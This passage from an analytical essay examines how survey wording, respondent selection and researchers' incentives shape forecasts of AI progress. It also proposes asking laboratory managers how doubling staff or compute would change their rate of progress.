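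The questions are also about progress in capabilities, most of which came from improving deep learning and then the transformer. A respondent might reasonably think that half as many researchers would have made three quarters of those improvements, and still have no idea whether they would have invented the transformer in 2017, in 2020 or not at all. That would depend on whether the smaller field included the transformer's inventors or someone else with the same idea, which is a separate question from how much the average researcher contributes.

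Small changes in wording can change forecasts a lot. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest AI Impacts survey, published in September 2026 from answers given in December 2024. The researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about every occupation, they gave 2098. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that people who named a year for a given probability put the even chance 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. If wording can double the forecast time, the medians on research inputs may be just as sensitive to it.

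Formal models also depend on judgment, because someone has to choose their assumptions. Grace and colleagues list forecasts of human-level or transformative AI with median years from 2052 to later than 3000. The latest date comes from a model based on insights, the approach closest to counting missing ideas. Between 2023 and 2025, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus moved from 2039 to 2031.

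Survey results also depend on who responds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. The AI Impacts surveys probably include too few researchers from the frontier laboratories, which publish less than they used to. For the latest survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses.

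Opinions also differ by employer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than people at frontier laboratories. Laboratory staff may know more about unpublished results, but they also own shares in companies whose value depends on rapid progress. Academics have an interest too, because universities have a stronger case for funding if AI still lacks an important idea.

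People outside both groups are not neutral either. Benson-Tilsen says he joined the debate because he thinks work on AI risk neglects plans that take more than ten years. Demski admits that his median date for superintelligence is decades away after he talks with Benson-Tilsen, but less than ten years away after he talks with some others. Few forecasters disclose such influences, though many are probably affected by them.

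### Asking the people who set the budgets

Laboratory managers can better judge the effect of more people and chips, because they decide how many people to hire and how many chips to buy. Cunningham and colleagues would ideally give research teams random amounts of staff and experimental compute, but this experiment would be expensive, although using AI labour in place of people would make it cheaper. The cheapest substitute they suggest is to ask managers how much more progress they would make if they doubled only their researchers, only their compute, or both.

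Comparing the three answers would show how well people and compute replace each other, which Whitfill and Wu's estimates could not settle. Suppose a manager expects progress to go 1.2 times as fast with twice the staff and 1.3 times as fast with twice the compute. If the two effects multiply, doubling both would make progress 1.56 times as fast. A higher answer, such as 1.9, would suggest that each input limits how much the other can add. The answer for doubling both also gives λ, leaving aside any AI labour. An answer of 1.56 corresponds to a λ of about 0.64, and 1.9 to about 0.93.

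Even honest answers would describe the manager's own laboratory rather than the field. A manager would rightly count rediscovering a rival's secret as progress, although it adds nothing to what the field knows. Managers would also think mainly of the next model. Asking each question twice, once about improving language models and once about finding something to replace them, would make the survey more useful, as would asking how many people the laboratory now has working on the replacement.
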